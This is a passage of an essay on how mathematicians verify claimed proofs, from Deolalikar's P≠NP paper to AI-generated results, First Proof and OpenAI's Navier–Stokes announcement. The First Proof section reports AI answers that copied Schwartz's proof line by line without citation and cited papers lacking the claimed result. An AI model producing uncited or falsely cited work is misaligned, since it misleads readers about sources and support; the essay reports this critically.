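Candelas and his colleagues published two years before Jaffe and Quinn's article, but mathematicians treated the result much as Jaffe and Quinn would have wished. Morrison separated what he could derive mathematically from what he took from the mirror conjecture, and Katz wrote of "tentative calculations" and "predictions". Readers could see what remained to be proved, and the subject did not become a dead area. Anyone who supplied the proof would have a theorem of their own, and Givental, and Lian, Liu and Yau, became famous for their papers doing so.

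The dispute over the cubics is more awkward for Jaffe and Quinn. If everyone had used their labels, the correct number would have been called "speculative" and the wrong one would have counted as the result of a rigorous method. This is compatible with their analogy with physics, since experiments also go wrong and a good theory sometimes exposes the mistake. But it means that a reader should not assume the rigorous side is right in every disagreement. The physicists' agreement with two known counts and the divisibility of their coefficients were good reasons to suspect the program even before Ellingsrud and Strømme found the bug.

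Their rule about credit has held up less well. It would have reserved a major share for the people who proved the formula, but most accounts begin with the computation by Candelas and his colleagues. Katz and Morrison (2022), for example, begin *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic* with this "famous computation". This fits Atiyah and Schwarz's claim that mathematicians give credit according to how much the idea and the proof each contributed.

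Mirror symmetry was also unusually easy to test. It predicted an exact number for each degree, and geometers could calculate some of those numbers without using physics. Most of the speculations that worried Jaffe and Quinn could not be checked this way. In 1973, for example, Dobrushin and Minlos announced a general statement with no numbers to check, so mathematicians who believed them could rely only on their reputations.

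## How well do online crowds check claimed breakthroughs?

On August 7, 2010, a blogger revealed that Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had sent a few experts a claimed proof that P ≠ NP for private comment. Whether P equals NP is the main open question in theoretical computer science, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* reports that a dozen or so leading researchers dropped their other work for a week to examine the paper, and that readers left more than 1,000 comments on one blog.

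The blog belonged to Richard Lipton. In 1979 he, De Millo and Perlis had argued that people believe theorems because of this kind of scrutiny. Kenneth Regan, who helped him run the blog, gives a day-by-day account in their book *People, Problems, and Proofs* (2013).

### An argument that proved too much

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Deolalikar worked on satisfiability, the NP problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x is true or y is false or z is true". If a fast method could solve every such list, P would equal NP.

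Statistical physicists had found that when these conditions are random, the solutions can form many clusters that are far apart. Deolalikar argued that a fast algorithm can handle only sets of solutions that fairly few parameters can describe, and that these clustered sets need more.

Several researchers soon asked whether his argument would also apply to easy problems. In a problem called XOR-SAT, each condition requires either an odd or an even number of the variables in a group to be true. A computer can solve it like a set of simultaneous equations. If an odd number of x, y and z are true, and an even number of x and y are, then z must be true. But the solutions of random XOR-SAT problems form similar clusters, so Deolalikar's argument seemed to show, wrongly, that XOR-SAT is hard.

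Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, stated the general principle that a proof is wrong if a slight variation of it would also prove something false. Deolalikar replied that XOR-SAT does have a simple description, because its conditions are linear. Critics called this circular. People know the simple description of XOR-SAT because they know how to solve it, and satisfiability might have one that nobody has found yet.

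The computer scientist Ryan Williams made the objection sharper. Take a solvable formula and one of its solutions, then replace every variable that is true in that solution by its opposite. For example, the solution in which x and z are true and y is false turns the first formula below into the second:

$$(x\vee y)\wedge(\neg x\vee z)\quad\longrightarrow\quad(\neg x\vee y)\wedge(x\vee\neg z)$$

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". With the values of x, y and z written in order as T or F, the first formula has the solutions TFT, TTT, FTF and FTT, and the second has FFF, FTF, TTT and TTF. Corresponding pairs of solutions differ in the same number of places, so the two sets have the same shape. But making every variable false solves the second formula. Every solvable formula has a counterpart with the same shape of solutions that can be solved this way, so no argument based only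 on that shape can show that satisfiability is hard.

### The logic was too weak

Deolalikar had translated P into logic using a theorem that Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved in the 1980s. They showed that if the objects come in some order, the properties a computer can test in polynomial time are exactly those that a certain logic can express. Formulas in this logic build up a relation in stages, applying the same rule until it adds nothing new.

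Suppose we know only which item in a list comes immediately after which, and want to define "earlier than". We can say that a is earlier than b if b comes immediately after a, or if a is already earlier than some c that is earlier than b. The first stage covers items one place apart, the second covers items up to two places apart, the third up to four, and so on, so a list of 1,000 items needs about ten stages.

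Deolalikar simplified the logic by allowing the stages to build up only sets of single items, not relations between pairs, and by assuming that no stage depends on the order of the items. The definition of "earlier than" breaks both restrictions. Immerman explained this in a letter that Lipton (2010) published in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof* on August 12, and concluded that the restricted logic cannot express everything in P. Even if the rest were right, the paper would have shown only that satisfiability lies outside a class smaller than P.

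Urquhart (2010), in *P NP Buzz*, credits Albert Atserias and Anuj Dawar with raising similar but less detailed objections earlier. Dawar also noted that the restricted logic cannot express XOR-SAT, or even whether a set has an even number of members, which helps explain why the argument made XOR-SAT look hard.

Terence Tao found a third problem on August 14. Deolalikar's phrase about describing solutions with few parameters could mean either that the set of solutions has a simple description or that it is the projection, a kind of shadow, of a larger set that has one. A fast algorithm uses extra working variables, so at best it guarantees the second. But a shadow can be more complicated than the object that casts it. For example, a solid with six flat faces can cast an eight-sided shadow. In a comment on Lipton and Regan (2010), *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*, Tao said that if Deolalikar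 had written down a precise definition, he would probably have found the difficulty himself before showing anyone the paper.

### Other claims

Crowds and experts have since judged several other famous claims.

| Claim | Drew attention | Who judged it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deolalikar: P ≠ NP | August 7, 2010 | Immerman, Williams, Tao and others | about a week |
| Zhang: gaps between primes | May 13, 2013 | journal referees | three weeks, before most people had heard of it |
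| Otelbaev: Navier–Stokes | January 2014 | "sup", Montgomery-Smith, Tao | less than a year |
| Blum: P ≠ NP | August 11, 2017 | Razborov and others | 19 days |
| Chen: lattice problems | April 10, 2024 | Wu and Vidick, separately | 8 days |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and another Clay prize is offered for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. (OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof about these equations in 2026.) Mukhtarbay Otelbaev, a mathematician in Kazakhstan, claimed a solution, written in Russian. On January 24, 2014, Physics Today's *Fluid-dynamics proof may claim million-dollar math prize* reported that most mathematicians were waiting for a translation.

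A user called "sup" posted a counterexample to the main theorem of Otelbaev's paper on the online forum dxdy. According to a page at the University of Warwick, Stephen Montgomery-Smith tidied it up for an English-language site, where Tao simplified it and dealt with Otelbaev's proposed repair. The Aperiodical (2014) printed the message, beginning "To my shame", in which Otelbaev admitted the error to Montgomery-Smith.

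Norbert Blum, of the University of Bonn, claimed to prove P ≠ NP in *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem* (2017). His argument concerned circuits, which combine inputs using AND, OR and NOT gates. Researchers can prove that some tasks need enormous circuits when NOT gates are not allowed, and Blum claimed that one of their methods also works when they are. But Éva Tardos had already described a function that is easy to compute but needs exponentially large circuits without NOT gates. Lipton (2020) says that Blum's proof failed because it would have shown this easy function to be hard. Vice reports that a forum user wrote to Alexander Razborov, whose work Blum had built on, and Razborov replied that the main argument contradicted one of his own results.

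A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding its shortest step becomes very hard as the number of dimensions grows, and many of the encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers rely on this difficulty. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the answer. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that the result, if correct, would not quite break the main encryption systems but would be "an extremely big deal".

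Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, quotes the note that Chen added on April 18. Hongxun Wu and, independently, Thomas Vidick had found a bug in Step 9 that day, and Chen did not know how to fix it. That step needed a quantum state to repeat at regular intervals, but the state did not.

### What people checked first

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, bet $200,000 against Deolalikar's proof before he had read it in detail. He explained why in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. The first sign is that the author cannot immediately say why the proof fails for XOR-SAT and other easy relatives of satisfiability. Aaronson was fairly sure that this test had refuted every attempt he had seen. Other signs are that the proof does not account for known fast methods, yields no weaker results along the way, and does not imply the limits on computers that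 are already proved.

These tests are quick because they don't require finding the faulty step. A reader of Lipton's blog recalled a Berkeley professor who phoned his former supervisor, Serge Lang, with a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function. Lang asked which properties of the function the proof used. He then said there must be a mistake, because another function had all those properties but did not satisfy the hypothesis.

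Finding the mistake in a proof can take longer than showing that there is one. Blum withdrew his paper on August 30, writing "The proof is wrong" and promising to explain why. His explanation, *The mistake in “A Solution of the P versus NP Problem”* (2017), is dated October 11. It starts from the fact that, given Tardos's function, the proof of one of his theorems had to be wrong.

A flawed proof can pass easy tests. In *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, Aaronson says that Blum's clearly written paper passed many of the most obvious checks. It failed a harder one on his list, which is that a proof must take known fast methods into account. One of these is semidefinite programming, the usual way to compute functions like Tardos's. Chen's paper contradicted no known theorem, because nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve lattice problems quickly. Wu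 and Vidick had to follow the algorithm as far as Step 9 to find the error.

A proof that passes every test can still be wrong, but it is worth reading, and Aaronson warned against using the author's credentials to decide that. Yitang Zhang, for example, was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire when he sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Klarreich reports in *Prime Gap* that the editors fast-tracked the paper because it was very clear and its author had complete command of recent work. Three weeks later, a referee's report called the main results "of the first rank".

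When Zhang spoke at Harvard on May 13, 2013, Riehl (2013, *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*) had already heard that the referees were satisfied with his proof, and the journal accepted the paper on May 21. The proof refined the method of Goldston, Pintz and Yildirim. Granville and Soundararajan had found an error in an earlier version of that method. Zhang's claim was also weaker than the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2.

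Afterwards, in June, Tao started a Polymath project, run on blogs and a wiki, to understand Zhang's proof and lower his bound. Kalai (2013) reports in *Polymath8* that the bound had fallen to 5,414 within two months, and Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes* gives 4,680 as the result of that stage. James Maynard and Tao then found a much simpler proof with a bound of 600, which a second stage of the project reduced to 252 and finally to 246. The participants had to read Zhang's argument closely to find where it could be tightened, so they checked it as they improved it.

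### Who did the checking

Relatively few of the people who looked at Deolalikar's paper found its faults, and they tended to be specialists in the tools he had used. Immerman, for example, had helped prove the theorem that Deolalikar misapplied. Newcomers could still contribute if they had a good argument. Readers could check a counterexample from "sup" without knowing who that was, and a commenter called "vloodin", whose identity Regan never learned, helped clarify the problem with projections.

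Someone also had to keep track of the comments. On the first evening, Regan suggested that Deolalikar's logic might describe a class smaller than P. He was right, but nobody replied, and other discussions soon pushed his comment down the page. By the next evening, Regan and Lipton had sorted the objections into four groups. On August 10, Tao, Timothy Gowers, Gil Kalai, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the two bloggers began collecting everything on a wiki.

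Tao thought the different lines of criticism helped one another. When Deolalikar answered the objections about logic by promising to remove some of the logical machinery, people looked harder at the rest of the argument and found the confusion about projections. This is close to the process Lakatos described, in which critics test one lemma after another, except that Deolalikar did little of the repair in public.

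Deolalikar sent Lipton a reply about the easy problems and later posted a three-page synopsis, but Lipton and Regan complained that he had not engaged with Immerman's main point. He then took the drafts off his web page. Lipton (2011), in *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later*, found the claim still on that page but no public revised paper. By 2013 the revision had reportedly grown to 200 pages, and Deolalikar still said he had fixed everything. Chen, by contrast, added his note on the day he learned of the bug and thanked the people who found it, so nobody had to wonder whether he had an answer.

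### Claims without a crowd

During the 2010 discussion, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo said he was distressed to see so many people spending time on a paper that he did not consider a serious attempt. Tao replied that pooling the work had probably saved time, since dozens of experts might otherwise have read the whole paper separately. That seems right for a claim that everyone was going to hear about. But Aaronson thought such a "heroic effort" would not scale if claims of this standard came several times a year. The same difficulty arose when people began submitting AI proofs to a website of Paul Erdős's open problems.

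Most claims get far less attention than this. The Register's *P≠NP proof fails, Bonn boffin admits* (2017) counts more than 100 failed attempts on the question before Blum's. According to Gerhard Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page*, only one of the many papers it lists has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, survived thorough checking by experts and won general acceptance. That paper, by Mihalis Yannakakis, shows only that one approach to the question cannot work.

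A less famous claim can stand for much longer than Deolalikar's did. The logician Lew Gordeew posted a paper on P versus NP on May 2, 2020, and withdrew it in February 2021 because of a calculation error. That April, he had to tell a mailing list that he had already withdrawn it, and added that he was checking a new version in the proof assistant Isabelle (Gordeew 2021, *On Lev Gordeev's "On P Versus NP"*).

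Silence during those nine months doesn't imply acceptance, because experts may not have looked at the claim. A journal's approval can be just as hard to interpret. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search", whose abstract claims a result stronger than P ≠ NP. One of its authors is a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. According to a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the journal's board includes experts in the subject, and all those the writer knew personally had said they knew nothing of the paper.

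## How did mathematicians receive AI-generated results from 2023 to mid-2026?

Experts spent a week on Deolalikar's paper because it claimed to settle a famous problem. AI systems began producing mathematical results in late 2023, and by 2026 they were producing more than experts had time to read. How readily mathematicians believed one of these results depended mostly on how much of it a computer could check.

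### Programs, formal proofs and prose

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, combines a language model that writes short programs with a second program that runs and scores them. The model then tries to improve on the best ones. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) mentions new cap sets among FunSearch's results. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are an example. Any two points rule out exactly one other, so (0,1) and (1,0) rule out (2,2) because the three add up to (3,3). The six pairs here rule out only points that contain a 2, and none of the four points does.

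A computer can check all 124,750 pairs in a set of 500 points almost instantly. Anyone could therefore run FunSearch's program to list the points and then test them, so it did not matter how the model had found the program.

In 2024 another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in Lean for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry, it earned 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. Experts first translated the problems into formal language (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). Lean's kernel checked AlphaProof's proofs, so people had to judge only whether the translations were faithful. The proofs were still unpleasant to read, with "numerous redundant or inexplicable steps", as Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age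 of AI*.

At the 2025 olympiad, the prominent AI solutions were in ordinary prose, so people had to grade them. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that the company's general-purpose model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Human grading works well at an olympiad because the graders already know how to solve the problems and the proofs are short. AI graders were less reliable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially entered the 2026 olympiad and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave two of its six proofs only one point each, though AI graders had credited both.

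### Old answers and unread ones

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had in fact found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

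This claim was wrong because the solutions were old, so refuting it did not require finding an error in a proof. A proof assistant cannot detect whether a solution is new. Bloom could, although his list had helped to cause the mistake, since "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution.

Klowden and Tao describe a related problem. Tao helped organise literature searches with AI tools, and the participants posted their results on an open-problem site, including reports that they had found nothing. In later searches, the tools treated these posts as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything new.

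People also began to submit AI-generated proofs to Bloom's site. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, counted dozens by August 2026. He thinks many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check the proof. Some submitters say they are not qualified to check the proofs themselves.

That August, OpenAI released ten more proofs, from an internal version of its Astra model, and this time it supplied Lean files. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve. Bloom called the results "big news". SiliconANGLE points out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem, and that none of the ten proofs had been peer reviewed.

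Acuaviva and Acuaviva relied on human reading instead. They used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and other OpenAI software to prove five results about Banach spaces, which are usually infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. They chose the field because they knew it well enough to check the output. They read the proofs, made sure that the cited theorems applied, corrected minor mistakes and took responsibility for the result. Readers can trust these proofs about as much as they trust the pair's other work, but this method produces trustworthy proofs only as fast as specialists can read them.

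### First Proof

Companies had chosen which of these successes to announce. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set up a more independent test, First Proof, which anyone could try. They published ten questions from their own research and briefly kept the answers encrypted so that no AI system could look them up (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. But the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and could not always tell how much people had helped. OpenAI said that for some problems it had used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts.

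Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that one wanted to say, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Klowden and Tao explain that mathematicians form a first impression of a proof from its "smell", the signs that its author understands the subject, but a fluent AI proof can have all the usual signs while containing an elementary error.

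Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, therefore ran the next test themselves. They collected ten more problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. They gave each of four AI systems all ten problems at once, with 24 hours to answer and no further human input. The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times. A UCLA team co-led by Tao built one harness, a Princeton team built another, and a group from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built the third.

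Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them. At least two graded each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An answer with a mathematical gap needed only minor revisions, and so passed, if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone checking the correction. Nature reported that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

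Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

Another problem concerned weighted coin tosses. Each coin comes up heads with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p? With two equal weights and p = 0.6, both coins must come up heads, which has probability 0.36, so the claim fails. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two must, and

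$$3(0.4)^2(0.6)+(0.4)^3=0.352<0.4.$$

The same two examples cover every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Even the people who set the problem do not know the full answer for smaller p, though they had proved the claim for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to an old conjecture. The ETH–Aarhus system did not make this connection, but it proved the claim for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It also proved it for p = 2/k with k at least 6, which the referees thought was new. UCLA's answer depended on a lemma, and the referees found a counterexample to it.

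The most awkward passes were on a problem by Richard Schwartz, who recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. His new problem asked for the same bound when triangles of the strip can be stretched and squeezed. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, two of them without citing it. One copied parts of the proof line by line, including its labels, which would probably have got a human author's paper rejected at once. The organisers had told referees not to fail a correct answer for its citations, so a journal might not publish an answer that passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got "six or seven" problems basically right.

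The score of seven out of ten is not a success rate for research mathematics, because every human proof was short and the organisers had dropped two candidate problems after preliminary AI tests led to results in the literature. On the other hand, the models used in those tests had failed on all ten remaining problems. First Proof also accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it published the answers, the referees' reports and the costs, so others can check its verdicts.

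ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten problems for $117. The ETH–Aarhus system, which did best, cost $3,186. Specialists wrote at least 78 reports to check the 39 answers from the four systems, and met for two days at Harvard. Moskowitz reports that some correct answers were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Abouzaid described "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the second batch.

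### Do AI systems write proofs differently?

First Proof's referees often complained that answers treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some answers justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general pattern by asking three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the models received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions they could cite, but not Euclid's proof.

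Li and colleagues compared the sets of items that two proofs cite, A and B, by calculating

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number that both cite divided by the number that either cites. If Euclid cites three propositions and a model cites two of them and two definitions, J is 2/5. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another but only 0.37 with Euclid. About 40 percent of their citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 percent of Euclid's. Asking GPT-6 Astra, one of the other models, to prefer later propositions made almost no difference.

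Much of this gap probably reflects what Euclid leaves unsaid. According to the study's own classification, about 68 percent of the Opus proofs followed his argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were, while about 27 percent took a different route. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route for only 34 propositions, and GPT-6 Astra for 161. An AI system classified the proofs, but two experts reviewed a sample of those it labeled as taking a different route and everything it marked as an error.

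Starting from definitions does not always make a proof harder to read. Proposition 18 of Book V says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, but a model went back to the definition of proportion. According to that definition, the first two ratios are equal when ma is greater than, equal to or less than kb exactly as mc is to kd, for all whole numbers m and k. A direct proof can then use

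$$m(a+b)>nb \iff ma>(n-m)b,$$

and the same statement for c and d. When n is greater than m, the definition with k = n − m says that the two right-hand sides agree, and likewise for "equal to" and "less than". When it isn't, m(a + b) and m(c + d) are always the larger. Li and colleagues suggest that building from definitions may help explain why people find AI proofs hard to follow, but they did not test this on readers.

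### Tao's five stages

Tao's essay, based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work. He then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. Solving as many as possible is a poor goal, because it rewards wrong proofs. Adding verification does not fix it, because nobody may understand the verified proof. By repairing the goal in this way he arrives at five stages:

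1. Somebody, or some system, generates a proof.
2. Experts or a proof assistant verify it.
3. An author explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it.
5. The community makes it canonical, by finding its natural form and best proof and putting it into textbooks.

AI is speeding up the first two stages most. Tao expects proofs to pile up before each later stage, since referees are volunteers and textbooks take years. If a journal's referees can read 100 papers a year and 300 arrive, 200 will go unread even if all 300 are correct.

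One could object that this is not new, since mathematicians already ignored most new theorems when Ulam made his estimate. One reply, from Klowden and Tao, is that proofs used to take so much effort that people mostly worked on questions their colleagues cared about. If proofs become easy to produce, their existence no longer shows that anybody thought the question worth the trouble.

Tao also thinks that explanations can be too polished. A human author's apologies and unusually careful lemmas show readers where the difficulty lies. Tao learned Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through Bourgain's papers, and reproduces a page he annotated in frustration when he was young.

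He recommends giving less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition, refereeing and textbooks. Software might help filter submissions, but he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees. His firmest rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on it at an expert level. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete "even if it has been formally verified".

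This rule would deal with many of the proofs on Bloom's site that nobody has vouched for. Some submitters admit that they could not give such a talk. The rule would also let colleagues ask questions, and Thurston thought such exchanges conveyed mathematics far better than print. But it would keep a verified theorem out of the journals until somebody understood it, even if others could already use it, as in the example of Haken manifolds.

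### The Leiden Declaration

Tao calls the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) an excellent starting point for a response. A working group wrote it after a conference in Leiden and published it on June 2, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Nine days after publication, Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, reported in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that it had more than 2,100 signatures.

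The declaration names five threats:

- AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and formalizations can mislead too, if they mistranslate the concepts.
- Models draw on published work without citing it, and some developers obtained that work by violating copyright.
- Jobs and funding may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake.
- Companies announce results in press releases before mathematicians can evaluate them.
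- Researchers may choose questions because AI can answer them, and lose some of their understanding of the field.

The declaration asks authors to disclose their tools in a separate section of each paper, in line with existing guidelines from many journals and publishers. Under it, credit and responsibility should stay with people, who must also search actively for the sources behind an AI system's ideas. It calls on professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to consider requiring human descriptions of central arguments and, where appropriate, formal verification. It also calls on governments to regulate the AI industry and on developers to stop training on mathematicians' work without consent.

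The declaration's supporters disagree about how to work with AI. The Fields Medallist Peter Scholze says in The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* that he does mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text. Tao, who endorsed the declaration, used AI to turn his lecture slides into an essay and disclosed this. Johannes Schmitt belonged to the working group and helped build the ETH–Aarhus system.

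Regulation is also disputed. In March, Klowden and Tao argued that strict rules would now mainly restrict good uses of AI, such as speeding up research, without stopping wasteful or malicious ones. They left open whether a large enough public benefit could justify training AI on other people's work.

The complaint about press releases applies to some results more than others. The Next Web points out that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a peer-reviewed venue. But when a company publishes Lean files with its announcement, as OpenAI did in August, anyone can check the proofs before a referee sees them. Lean cannot show that a result is new or valuable, and the GPT-5 claim failed because its results were not new. In September 2026, the month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, twenty-five Fields Medallists wrote in an open letter that solving problems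 is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

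## What happened when OpenAI announced a machine-checked Navier–Stokes proof?

The Clay prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, or singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that blow-ups can happen, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Most mathematicians soon believed the result because of the Lean proof, but those who tried to read the paper learned little from it.

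### What OpenAI proved

The equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction, which is high in honey) and f is any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid. The second means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

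Blow-ups are easy to produce if the force can be anything. One can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the first equation and let f be whatever is left over. But f then usually becomes infinite too, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. A much simpler equation has the same difficulty:

$$x'=x^2+f.$$

If x = 2/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, then x′ is 2/(1 − t)² and x² is 4/(1 − t)². So f must be −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. But if x = 1/(1 − t), then x′ and x² are equal, and f is zero.

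OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a similar balance. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms of the equation grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The fluid's energy stays finite.

Clay's official statement of the problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would settle it. In versions A and B, a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever, while in C and D, some smooth force can make a fluid break down. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, and B and D concern one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space. OpenAI proved C and D. This does not refute A or B, because a fluid that breaks down under an outside force might still stay smooth without one.

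### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI says its researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They were training a new model that was already more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they set groups of agents to work with it on every open Clay problem. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

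Nearly 100 agents first proved, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also used Codex, its programming tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. That group finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof.

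NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the Navier–Stokes work cost $6 million to $10 million. The paper is 166 pages long. According to the mathematician Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the Lean code has 616,000 lines, about three times as many as the seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years. Writing soon after the announcement, Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper.

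### Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. They had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they hurriedly published a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and they too had a Lean proof.

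Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who use pencil and paper rather than AI. Buckmaster explained the main ideas by telephone to Tao (2026), who summarised them in a post. The method is to start with a flow and repeatedly add small ripples, each much finer than the last. The existing flow amplifies the new ripples exponentially, so that they take over just in time for the next step. They barely affect the larger flow. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had managed this only with forces that were not completely smooth.

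In a public statement, Buckmaster complained about how OpenAI had behaved. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the main passages. Buckmaster says that OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after hearing about the pair's work. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. He also says OpenAI offered him a paper about its result on which Alpöge could not be a co-author. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied asking for Alpöge's name to be removed, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*

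In its announcement, OpenAI confirms that the rumour prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, or that anyone looked up specific user data. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. OpenAI says that after finishing its proof it contacted the pair, thinking they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and offered to announce the results together and recognise their priority.

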